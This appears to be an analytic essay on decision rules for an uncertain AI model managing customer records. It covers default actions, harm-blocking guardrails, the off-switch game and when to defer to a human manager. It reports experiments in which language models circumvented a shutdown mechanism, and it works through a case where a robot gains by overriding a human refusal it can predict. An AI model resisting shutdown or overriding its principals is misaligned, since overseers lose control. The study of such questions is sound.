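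Without Caution, the forced ranking can apply maximin to a smaller set of probabilities than the uncontroversial ranking uses. The assistant might treat a comparison as beyond dispute only if it holds at every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but base forced choices on the range from 0.5 to 0.7. It would then merge, but someone would have to choose the smaller range.

### When the rule forbids the default

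Wait is not the best action at any admitted weight, so an assistant that uses E-admissibility and falls back on Wait takes an action the rule forbids. Waiting can still be a bad choice if the default applies only when the rule permits several actions. With w between 0.46 and 0.54, the rule permits both Merge and Split, so the assistant would wait even though both are better than waiting at every weight.

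Bewley's rule avoids this mistake because it compares each action directly with the default. It keeps the default exactly when the default is maximal, so it fits naturally with maximality.

Randomising weakens the protection. A fair coin toss between Merge and Split beats Wait by 1 at every weight, so if the assistant may toss coins, under inertia it must toss one instead of waiting. Petrik and colleagues give a similar example in which one change to the current policy gains 1 under one model of the world and 0 under another, and a second change gains 0 under the first model and 1 under the other. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of ½. When the agent can choose any mixture and the admitted set is closed and convex, inertia keeps the default only if it is E-admissible. In the original database example, the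 assistant waits only because the company forbids it to randomise.

### Who names the default

Inertia favors whatever action the designer names as the default, even a reckless one. The table gives each action's smallest gain over each of three possible defaults as w ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Default | Merge | Split | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Merge | 0 | −16 | −9 |
| Split | −16 | 0 | −9 |

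No action has a positive smallest gain in any row, so the assistant always keeps its default. This matters because "doing nothing" can mean any of the three. If the company's software merges records every night unless someone cancels the job, doing nothing merges them. If the nightly job is instead Purge, which also deletes the backups, and w can be as high as 1, the assistant lets it run because no alternative is better than Purge at w = 1, whereas plain maximin would cancel it.

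The default also matters in public policy. Jin and colleagues study decisions such as whom to enrol in job training, using records in which past enrolment may have depended on unrecorded traits such as motivation. One of their rules enrols a person only if the lowest plausible effect of training is above zero. Suppose someone would earn between $20,000 and $30,000 with training and between $15,000 and $25,000 without it, and the two amounts vary independently. Plain maximin compares the minimums and enrols the person. Jin and colleagues' rule does not, because training might lower the person's earnings by $5,000. If enrolment were the default, the same reasoning would keep the person enrolled, because leaving might lower their earnings by $15,000.

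When the default's return is uncertain, the choice can also depend on how the policies are compared. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, the current policy returns 10 or −10, depending on an unknown fact, while a better policy returns 11 or −9 in the same two cases. The better policy gains 1 in both cases, so Bewley's rule adopts it. A standard test, interval dominance, compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the current policy's best, 10, and keeps the current one. Interval dominance can therefore keep a poor policy simply because that policy's return is uncertain.

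Some of this caution may be deliberate. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) models a person who might hold a new medical treatment to a higher standard than the existing treatment. The model matches Bewley's when the result of the status quo is certain, but when it is uncertain, even options very close to the status quo are incomparable with it.

### Unfinished tasks

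Waiting is a reasonable default before the assistant has changed the database, but stopping halfway through a merge is a different action. Half the addresses would have household records and half would not, and staff might not know which to trust. Suppose stopping there is worth −4 under reading 1 and −14 under reading 2. Finishing the merge is still worth 10 under reading 1 and −10 under reading 2, and restoring the original records is worth −2 under either. Finishing and restoring are then both better than stopping under both readings.

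With "stop" as the default, the assistant must do something else, but inertia does not determine whether it should finish or restore. With "restore" as the default, it restores the records, because finishing would be worse by 6 at w = 0.1. A designer who writes only "if unsure, do nothing" has overlooked this case, in which doing nothing is the worst option.

The loss from waiting can also grow. Suppose a deadline is approaching, so that waiting loses 1 point on the first day, 2 on the second and so on, and no new evidence arrives. Merge might be worth as little as −8, so the assistant waits for eight days and loses 36 points. On the ninth day, at every weight, Merge and Split are both better than waiting another day, and the assistant has to guess between them anyway. Judging the whole plan at the start would avoid this, because merging immediately is better at every weight than waiting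 eight days and then merging or splitting.

### Guardrails that look for plausible harm

A guardrail is a check that can block an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works, each with a probability given the evidence. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is above a threshold under any plausible theory.

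A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a certain fraction (the cut-off) of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. If three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and the cut-off is 0.2, the 30% theory passes because 30/90 is a third, but the 10% theory fails because 10/100 is a tenth.

If the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays on the plausible list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest estimate of harm on the list is no lower than the true probability of harm. This guarantee assumes that the true theory was among the original candidates. It can also require a very low cut-off. In a simulation by Bengio and colleagues with 1,024 equally likely candidates, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below about 0.00005.

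In the simulation, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. A guardrail with a harm threshold near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward, while a threshold near 1 blocked almost nothing and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

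Under this guardrail, unlike under E-admissibility, adding a hypothesis can only block more actions. Admitting many hypotheses is therefore much safer, but the guardrail may then block nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem.

Because the guardrail ignores benefits, the designer also has to account for the payoffs when setting the harm threshold. Suppose that harm means losing a distinction the company needs. The probability that Merge does harm is 1 − w, so a threshold of 0.55 blocks Merge when the lower limit of w is below 0.45, which is also when the company would wait under the inertia rule. If the loss from waiting were 5 instead of 1, the company would merge under that rule down to a lower limit of 0.25, and the designer would have to raise the threshold to 0.75 to match. Purge does harm with the same probability as Merge, but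 its loss is a hundred times larger, so the designer would need a separate and much lower threshold for irreversible harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also applies the idea to ambiguous instructions. Its guardrail raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. Under the second test, Merge and Split would both trigger a warning, leaving only Wait. If every action triggers a warning, the agent still needs a default. The simulation ended the episode at that point, but a company managing customer records does not have that option.

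Later work measures harm relative to a default. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions with probabilities and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by too much. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.70 in log-odds, and a rise from 50% to 60% is one of about 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would block an answer that caused the first rise but allow one that caused the second. A separate threshold limits the extra risk over the whole deployment. The estimate of harm is a single probability averaged over hypotheses, so a hypothesis that gives harm a high probability but has little weight may not be enough to block an answer.

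Bengio and colleagues state that this approach assumes withholding is the conservative option. Where withholding is risky, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, adds in its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The designer therefore still has to work out what the conservative action is for an assistant halfway through a merge.

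### What a default offers that a number does not

A manager can judge a default action much more easily than a pessimism weight such as α = 0.6. They can ask what the database will look like on Monday if the assistant waits all weekend, and object if the answer is unacceptable. The company can also improve a default, for example by keeping a clean copy of the records so that restoring them is quick. With a default, staff know what to expect when the assistant is unsure, whereas under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5, Merge and Split tie, so the assistant could do either.

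A default also reduces the need for a common scale when the assistant keeps the two readings separate. The zero point of each reading's scale is arbitrary, so the designer could subtract 20 from every payoff under reading 1 without changing which action is best under that reading. Merge would then be worth −10 on both readings, while Wait would be worth −21 under reading 1 and −1 under reading 2. This would change the plain maximin choice from Wait to Merge. With Wait as the default, Merge still gains 11 under reading 1 and loses 9 under reading 2, so Bewley's rule still selects Wait. Changing the units makes no difference either, because it cannot turn a loss into a gain. If several actions beat the default, however, choosing the one with the largest guaranteed gain requires a common scale, because it involves comparing points under one reading with points under the other.

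## Handing the choice to a human

A default action determines what the assistant does when it is unsure, but it doesn't answer the company's question. The assistant could instead ask a manager. Deferring takes time and can go wrong, so it has a value like any other action, and E-admissibility and maximality apply to it too.

### Asking as a fourth action

Suppose the assistant can also Ask. A manager tells it which reading is right, and it then merges or splits accordingly. The delay and the use of the manager's time reduce the payoff by 1, and the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e. Ask is therefore worth 10(1 − e) − 10e − 1 = 9 − 20e, whatever w is.

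If the manager never errs, Ask is worth 9. With w between 0.1 and 0.9, Merge and Split are each worth at most 8, so both rules permit only Ask. The assistant then needs no pessimism weight, default or tie-break to choose.

An error rate of 5% is enough to change this. Merge is at least as good as Ask when 20w − 10 ≥ 9 − 20e, or w + e ≥ 0.95. Since w can be as high as 0.9, Merge becomes permissible at e = 0.05. Split becomes permissible at the same error rate because w can be as low as 0.1.

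| Manager's error rate | Value of Ask | E-admissibility | Maximality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 5% | 8 | Merge, Split, Ask | Merge, Split, Ask | Ask |
| 30% | 3 | Merge, Split, Ask | Merge, Split, Ask | Ask |
| 47% | −0.4 | Merge, Split | Merge, Split, Ask | Ask |
| 60% | −3 | Merge, Split | Merge, Split, Wait | Wait |

Once the error rate passes 45%, Ask is worth less than 0. At every weight, either Merge or Split is worth at least 0, so E-admissibility excludes Ask. Maximality permits Ask up to an error rate of 50%, where Ask is worth the same as Wait.

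When several of these actions are permissible, the assistant needs a further rule, which can reintroduce the pessimism weight α. Merge scores 8 − 16α under the Hurwicz rule, so an assistant with an α of up to 9/16 asks only if the manager's error rate e is below 0.05 + 0.8α. This threshold is 25% if α is 0.25 and 45% if α is 0.5. The company can avoid using α only if the manager is wrong less than 5% of the time.

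Both rules require deferral exactly when Ask is strictly better than every other action under every admitted hypothesis. No other action can then pass either test. Otherwise, another action is at least as good as Ask under some hypothesis, and the best of the other actions under that hypothesis is E-admissible and therefore maximal. If the error rate is also uncertain, each hypothesis is a pair of values for w and e, and one pair that adds up to 0.95 is enough to let the assistant merge without asking.

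### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential formal model of the idea that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot has a probability distribution over it.

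A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. On average, this is at least as good as acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the game. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. There is a 60% chance that Alice would approve, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking her first is worth 18 on average.

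The result depends on the human's decision being related to U. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would do so whether the robot's action was good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by exposing itself to lightning. A robot that is certain of U also learns nothing about U from the human, and waits only if it believes the human will make no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think machines should always defer. They say, for example, that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

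In the off-switch game, the robot gains more from waiting when its probabilities for U are more spread out. By contrast, widening the set of admitted weights can free the assistant from having to ask but can never require it to. With a single weight of 0.5 and a manager who never errs, asking is worth 9 points more than guessing. If w may be anything from 0 to 1, the assistant knows less, yet both rules permit it to merge without asking, because asking loses a point at w = 1. They also permit Purge, which catastrophically deletes the backups, even though the manager never errs, because at w = 1 Purge is worth 11 and Ask only 9.

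### Hypotheses that leave nothing to ask

Asking does even worse under E-admissibility if the assistant keeps the two readings separate. Merge is worth 10 under reading 1, Split is worth 10 under reading 2, and Ask is worth 9 under both. Ask is never best, so E-admissibility forbids it, even if a wrong guess loses 1,000. Under each hypothesis, the assistant is like a robot that is certain of U. Maximality permits Ask, because Ask beats Merge under reading 2 and Split under reading 1, but it also permits Merge and Split.

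The same thing happens when w is the relative importance of household and individual records. Suppose the manager knows the right weight and picks the better action. At w = 0.9 that is Merge, so merging outright yields 8, while asking first yields 7 because 1 is subtracted for the question. At every other weight, asking also yields 1 less than taking the best action for that weight.

An assistant that follows E-admissibility will therefore accept some loss to ask about facts that a hypothesis leaves uncertain, but never to ask which hypothesis is right. This is a serious drawback in a rule meant for agents that are unsure what people want. A designer can avoid it by having each hypothesis assign some probability to each reading, as in the original example, but that works only if there is a fact about what the company meant.

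The payoffs also leave out the manager's authority as a reason to ask. If the company has never weighed the two goals, the manager is entitled to settle the matter and the assistant is not. A designer could count this as a benefit of asking, but someone would have to decide how large it is.

### Learning from people's choices

The off-switch game doesn't explain where the robot's probabilities come from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that step by treating the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The game goes as follows:

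1. The human has a utility function that the robot cannot see.
2. The human sends the robot a list of choices between options, for example whether to refund a customer at once or have the product sent back first.
3. The robot uses the list to form a probability distribution over the human's utility function.
4. The robot has a new option x that could replace the current one, o. It can carry out x, keep o, or let the human choose between them.

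The human tries to choose the better option, but random noise in their judgement sometimes makes them choose the worse one. If there is no noise, the robot never does better by avoiding the human's decision. If there is noise and the robot has no uncertainty, it never defers, because it is already certain which option is better and expects the human only to add mistakes. With both noise and uncertainty, whether the robot defers depends on whether what the human knows outweighs their mistakes.

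Benavoli and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 1,000 simulations. In each one they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the robot estimate the function in four ways. One method produced only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and a robot using it never deferred. The other three tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy and led to similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that even a rough measure of uncertainty is better than none. The simulations are not independent evidence about people, because the utilities and the mistakes both came from the model's assumptions.

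If sending a message to defer carries any penalty, however small, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes. A robot with uncertainty defers only if the expected benefit of the human's answer is at least as large as the penalty. In the database example, raising the penalty for asking from 1 to 2 lowers the value of Ask to 8 with a perfect manager, and both rules then permit Merge and Split as well. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending messages. A company imposes such a penalty when it trains its assistant to interrupt staff as little as possible.

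### When the human cannot rank the options

The model also covers people who care about several things and have no fixed way of weighing them. Such a person has several utility functions, each treated as one hypothesis, and their choices from a menu can follow either maximality or E-admissibility.

A robot can learn the utilities from such choices. In one example, the human has two hidden utilities. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on them, and a second scores 7.25 and 1.79, so the human keeps only the first. When choosing between the first and a third option, which scores 9.10 and 8.88, the human keeps both because each is better on one utility. The robot used 100 such choices among 60 options to recover two utilities that produce the same choices as the hidden ones.

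An assistant that learns its admitted set this way faces two limits. First, it can't tell from choices between pairs which of the two rules a person follows, so it has to see choices from longer menus. Second, it can learn only how each utility ranks the options from choices without noise. The sizes of the differences in utility come from its prior assumptions, and it needs those sizes to judge whether a question is worth asking.

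The usual way of training language models on human preferences doesn't collect this information, because annotators must say which of two answers is better even if they find them incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person in this position draws a new weight for each comparison. The person's choices then look like those of someone with a single utility who makes random mistakes, and makes more when the trade-off is sharper.

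A manager who weighs household records at 0.4 one day and 0.6 the next will ask for Split and then for Merge. If the assistant treats these changes as errors, it will estimate an error rate of about 50%, at which Ask is worth no more than Wait, so it could stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot rank the options.

They also prove a version of their main result for several utilities, in which the human lets x replace o only if x is clearly better. They find that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every utility.

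That guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose o is worth 0 on both of two utilities, and x is worth 5 on the first and −3 on the second.

| Robot's action | What happens | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | x replaces o | 5 | −3 |
| Do nothing | o stays | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | The human keeps o | 0 | 0 |

None of the three actions is dominated, so the robot may defer, but it may also impose x on a human who would have refused it. If deferring reduces utility even slightly, it is worse than doing nothing on both utilities and is no longer permissible.

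The proof applies the argument for a single utility to each utility in turn, which works when the same option is better on all of them. Benavoli and colleagues note this restriction. Without it, deferring can be dominated even when the human makes no mistakes. Suppose there are two utilities, and x is equally likely to be worth 10 on the first and −1 on the second, or −1 on the first and 10 on the second. The human knows which, but would keep o either way because x is slightly worse on one utility. Acting without asking is worth 4.5 on average on each utility, while deferring is worth 0 on each. The robot would therefore do better on both of the human's utilities, on average, by overriding a refusal it could predict. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the human's refusal has any authority of its own, which the payoffs again do not include.

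### Why an uncertain agent might not defer

Neth gives two reasons why uncertainty does not guarantee deference. The first is that the agent might not value learning. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities in the standard way. But exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems, and an advanced agent might well realise that its own updating could fail. The theorem also may not hold for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or have imprecise probabilities.

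The second reason is that people may misspeak, lie or deceive themselves about what they want. Suppose the hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, but 40.5 − 41ε if she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

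The threshold is so low because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If Alice wrongly refuses, she loses a booking worth 45 on average, whereas she loses only 5 on a booking she doesn't want. In the database example, the two mistakes are equally bad, and at w = 0.9 a free question would be worth asking as long as the manager erred less than 10% of the time. A designer therefore can't predict whether the agent will defer from the human's error rate alone.

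Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An agent that defers does what the human decides, whereas an agent that only learns hears the answer and then makes its own choice, so it can value every answer without following any of them. At ε = 2%, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to her is worth exactly 40 because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably go ahead if Alice is likely to be mistaken, provided that Rob's prior probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without their having to specify the right goal for the machine, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

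Using an admitted set instead of a single prior does not remove the problem. Under either rule, the assistant may skip the question if just one admitted hypothesis leaves so little uncertainty that the answer isn't worth having. An earlier paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), suggests looking for priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high. That might work, but choosing how strongly a prior should favour deferring is another way of choosing how cautious the agent should be.

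### Things only the assistant knows

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some of a user's files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be compatible with only version 1.0 or only version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0.

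| User's system | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code is being offered. A user with version 1.0 refuses, since running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 accepts, since it is worth 2. The expected payoff over all four cases is 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running old-style code without asking and asking only about new-style code. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking.

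Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it has no useful information that the human lacks, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. If the assistant could say which kind of code it had written, the user would run only compatible code, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But giving the human more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the assistant defer less often in the best joint policy.

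A manager deciding about the database needs the same kind of help. If the assistant has noticed that last night's backup failed, it should mention this when it asks, since a mistaken merge would be harder to undo. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees fail when the human and the machine have different beliefs. They suggest treating the two as separate parties who must reach an agreement, and leave the details to future work.

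### Declining a free answer

Neth cites two papers on imprecise probabilities, one from 2008 by Joseph Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld and one from 2016 by Bradley and Steele. The earlier example with a free clue showed that maximin can require an agent to pay to avoid information about an unrelated bet. Something similar can happen with an answer to the agent's own question, if the agent doesn't know how reliable the answer is.

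Suppose past requests have fixed w at 0.6, so that Merge is worth 2, Split −2 and Wait −1. The assistant can get a free reply from the manager through an online form, but somebody may have swapped the labels on its two boxes. The reply is right 90% of the time if the labels are correct and 10% of the time if they are swapped. The assistant has no idea how likely a swap is, so e can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

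Whichever reading the reply points to, the probability of reading 1 may now be anything from about 0.14 to 0.93. Before the reply, both rules permitted only Merge. After it, E-admissibility permits Merge and Split, and maximality also permits Wait. Maximin chooses Wait after either reply, so an assistant that uses maximin and can foresee this would rather merge at once than read the form.

| Plan | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
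|---|---|---|---|
| Merge without reading the reply | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Read the reply, then merge anyway | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Read the reply and follow it | 10 − 20e | −8 | 8 |
| Read the reply and do the opposite | 20e − 10 | −8 | 8 |

Both rules permit all four plans. Merging without reading the reply is one of the best plans when e is between 0.4 and 0.6, so an assistant may decline the free answer, though neither rule requires it to. As with the free clue, an assistant that expects to make a new choice after reading the reply has another reason to decline, because it might then split regardless of the reply.

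Good's theorem still holds for each hypothesis taken separately. An agent that was sure of one value of e, and used it both before and after the reply, would never expect to lose by reading the reply. The problem arises when the agent uses one hypothesis to justify reading the reply and another to justify what it does next.

If the assistant knew that e was between 0.1 and 0.3, following the reply would be worth at least 4, and both rules would require the assistant to read it. An agent with imprecise probabilities may therefore decline a free answer when the answer has no value under at least one admitted hypothesis. A company can prevent this by giving the assistant good evidence about how reliable its managers are.

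### Making the assistant ask

A designer can also make deferral a fixed rule instead of one of the actions the assistant compares. The assistant works out which of Merge, Split and Wait are permissible, and if more than one is, it has to ask.

| Range of w | Manager's error rate | Ask judged as an action | Ask imposed when several actions are permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0% | Must ask | Must ask |
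| 0.1 to 0.9 | 30% | May ask, merge or split | Must ask |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0% | Must ask | Merges |
| 0.1 to 1, with Purge available | 0% | May ask, merge or purge | Must ask |

The last row shows the main advantage of imposing deferral. If Purge is best under one of the hypotheses, the assistant now asks a question instead of destroying the backups. Adding hypotheses is safe again because, under this rule, it can only lead to more questions, provided at least one other action was already permissible. If the range of w were so narrow that Purge was the only permissible action, the assistant would go ahead without asking.

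In the third row, every weight from 0.6 to 0.9 favours Merge over Split, so the assistant merges without asking, even though at w = 0.6 there is a 40% chance that merging is wrong and a question would raise the expected value from 2 to 9. Several permissible actions are a sign that the hypotheses favour different actions, but the hypotheses can all favour the same action even when it is quite likely to be a mistake under each of them.

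A better rule is to ask whenever asking is permissible, so the assistant would ask in all four rows. With maximality, this is Bewley's inertia rule with Ask as the default action, so it has the same pessimism weight of 1. The weight does less harm here than when Wait is the default, since a manager who is usually right gets the task done.

The rule can still be wasteful. Suppose w is exactly 0.8 and the manager's error rate is somewhere between 10% and 60%. Merge is worth 6, while Ask may be worth anything from −3 to 7. The rule makes the assistant ask, although asking gains at most 1 over merging and could lose as much as 9. Excluding error rates that the manager's record makes implausible would be better, but someone would again have to choose a cut-off.

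An assistant that looks after a thousand databases and asks about each one uses 1,000 points of other people's time, and managers who get that many questions will probably read them less carefully. If the same reading applies to every database, one question is enough. With that question's one point spread over a thousand databases, skipping it becomes permissible only at an error rate of about 10%, instead of 5%. But one wrong answer now damages every database, so the company might want two managers to confirm it.

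Benavoli and colleagues discuss how to make an agent obey such a rule even when it would gain more by disobeying, using an instruction to shut down as their example. A designer could add a bonus for obeying, but it would have to exceed anything the agent could gain by carrying on, and that gain grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the agent could then no longer rank a well-done task above a badly done one. They therefore propose a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they obey the instruction and uses the tasks only to break ties. Thornley's proposal instead relies on gaps in the agent's preferences.

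A strict priority works best for a simple command like "shut down". Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive, because driving always carries some risk. An absolute rule to ask when in doubt would have a similar problem, since almost every task involves some doubt. The designer would have to define precisely what counts as doubt, for instance by fixing the admitted set in advance.

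Writing the rule down doesn't ensure the assistant will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and others, in which language models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages. A company would be wiser to block the assistant's changes to the live database until a manager approves them.

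Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter combined deferral with explicit pessimism in a 2020 paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their idealised agent applies maximin to its expected reward over a set of world models. This makes it reluctant to explore, so at each step it may hand control to a mentor, who can be a human, and learn from what the mentor does. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

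The size of the set depends on a number the designer chooses, and a larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. The mentor makes caution less of a handicap, because the agent can learn from the mentor's actions instead of doing nothing. But the mentor doesn't choose the number, and the number matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the mentor's past behaviour is least informative.

### Who draws up the menu

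So far the manager has only had to say which reading is right. An assistant that uses a set-valued rule could instead show the manager the permissible actions and let them choose, so the rule would determine which options they see. In the original example, the list under E-admissibility would contain Merge and Split but not leaving the database alone until Monday, even if the manager would prefer that. Maximality would include it. Under E-admissibility, the investor with ten stocks would also not see stock 8, the safer investment that the rule narrowly excludes.

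A veto gives the manager even less control. Suppose the assistant proposes Merge, and the records stay as they are if the manager refuses. The veto prevents the damage from a wrong guess but doesn't get the task done. Ignoring the penalty for asking, the proposal is worth 10 under reading 1 and −1 under reading 2, or 11w − 1 on average. Proposing Split is worth 10 − 11w. At w = 0.5 each proposal is worth 4.5, whereas a manager who could name the right reading would get 10. Both rules permit either proposal when w lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the assistant still needs a way to pick one.

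An assistant that chooses what to propose can also choose for the wrong reasons. Benavoli and colleagues compare three strategies:

- The "natural" strategy proposes the option with the largest expected improvement.
- The "collaborative" strategy also allows for the human's mistakes, and favours improvements that the human is likely to recognise.
- The "corporate" strategy proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept.

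If the robot knows the utilities and the human makes no mistakes, the first two strategies propose the best available option. The corporate strategy may propose any option that is even slightly better than the current one. Benavoli and colleagues chose the name "corporate" because this strategy leads to many more messages, which suits a company that charges for use.

If a company measures its assistant by how often managers approve its proposals, it rewards the corporate strategy and makes approval one more proxy. The company could instead require the assistant to list every maximal action with its worst result, and to include Wait whether or not the rule permits it. Managers would have more to read, but before approving Purge they could see that it might lose 1,000.

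## Experiments in which machines give people a set of options

A list of options helps only if people choose well from it. Several experiments have tested whether they do, though few of the systems use E-admissibility or maximality to make the list. Most use conformal prediction, which lets the designer choose how often the list contains the right answer. This rate is called the coverage.

### Lists built to contain the right answer

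Conformal prediction works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability. The designer collects a calibration set of past cases with known answers and scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. With 99 cases and a target coverage of 90%, the 90th lowest score becomes the threshold. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every answer the model gives a probability above 0.15.

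*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds on average over cases. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases and the calibration cases could have come in any order. Even a weak model can reach the chosen coverage, but its lists will be longer.

Coverage is a different criterion from either rule. Suppose someone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and must predict the next toss. Both rules permit only heads, which has the higher expected accuracy, but that guess is wrong 40% of the time. A list with 90% coverage would have to include tails at least three times out of four. If the probability of heads could instead be anything from 45% to 55%, both rules would permit either guess, and the list would always contain the correct answer.

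A list with high coverage can also support a very bad action, because coverage doesn't depend on payoffs. Suppose a model correctly gives reading 1 a probability of 95%, and the list contains only that reading. Purge is the best action under reading 1, but its expected value over all the readings is about −40.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines what guarantee would justify a natural way to act on such sets, which is to pick the action whose worst outcome within its set is best. This rule, maximin, picks Purge here because the set leaves out the case in which the company loses its records. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) accounts for outcomes outside the sets by minimising expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage. If the coverage is 95% for this kind of request, Purge could be worth as little as −40, while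 Merge is worth at least 9, so the assistant merges. Both methods put a pessimism weight of 1 on whatever they treat as still uncertain.

### Classifiers that use the two rules

Credal classifiers assign labels to cases using a credal set instead of a single distribution, so they can apply either rule directly. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) notes that if the credal set contains the true distribution, the resulting list of labels is sure to contain the best prediction under that distribution. That prediction can still be wrong, as heads can be in the coin example.

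*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) evaluates credal sets by how often they contain the true distribution and how small they are. Enlarging a set makes it more likely to contain the true distribution but worsens its score on size, so the method is designed to find sets that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Someone still has to choose among those sets. It is also hard to check outside a benchmark whether a set contains the true distribution, because an ordinary case has only one outcome, which does not reveal the probabilities behind it.

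Lists of options can become unmanageably long when each option is a ranking. *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen, 2022) applies both rules to ranking tags by how likely they are to fit an item. Ten tags can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. The paper proves that comparing two rankings under maximality requires considering only the pairs of tags they order differently. For example, suppose two rankings of four tags differ only in whether tag 2 comes last or first. Putting it last is better under every admitted distribution if the probabilities of the other three tags always add up to more than three times the probability of tag 2. This holds whatever the order of the other three tags, so one check settles the comparison for all six of their possible orders. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how long the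 lists would be on real data.

Researchers need a way to score lists of labels in order to compare a classifier that returns them with one that returns single labels. Discounted accuracy gives a list of m labels 1/m of a point if it contains the true label and nothing otherwise. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) illustrates the weakness of this score with two doctors. One picks between two possible diagnoses at random, and the other always names both. Each averages half a point per visit, although only the second admits to not knowing. One remedy is to give a pair that contains the true label more than half a point, usually 0.65 or 0.8.

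*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) describes other scores, including recall, which does not penalise long lists, and the F-measure, which has an adjustable setting β. The table shows several scores for a model that gives one label a probability of 70% and the other 30%. Naming only the more likely label earns 0.7 points on average.

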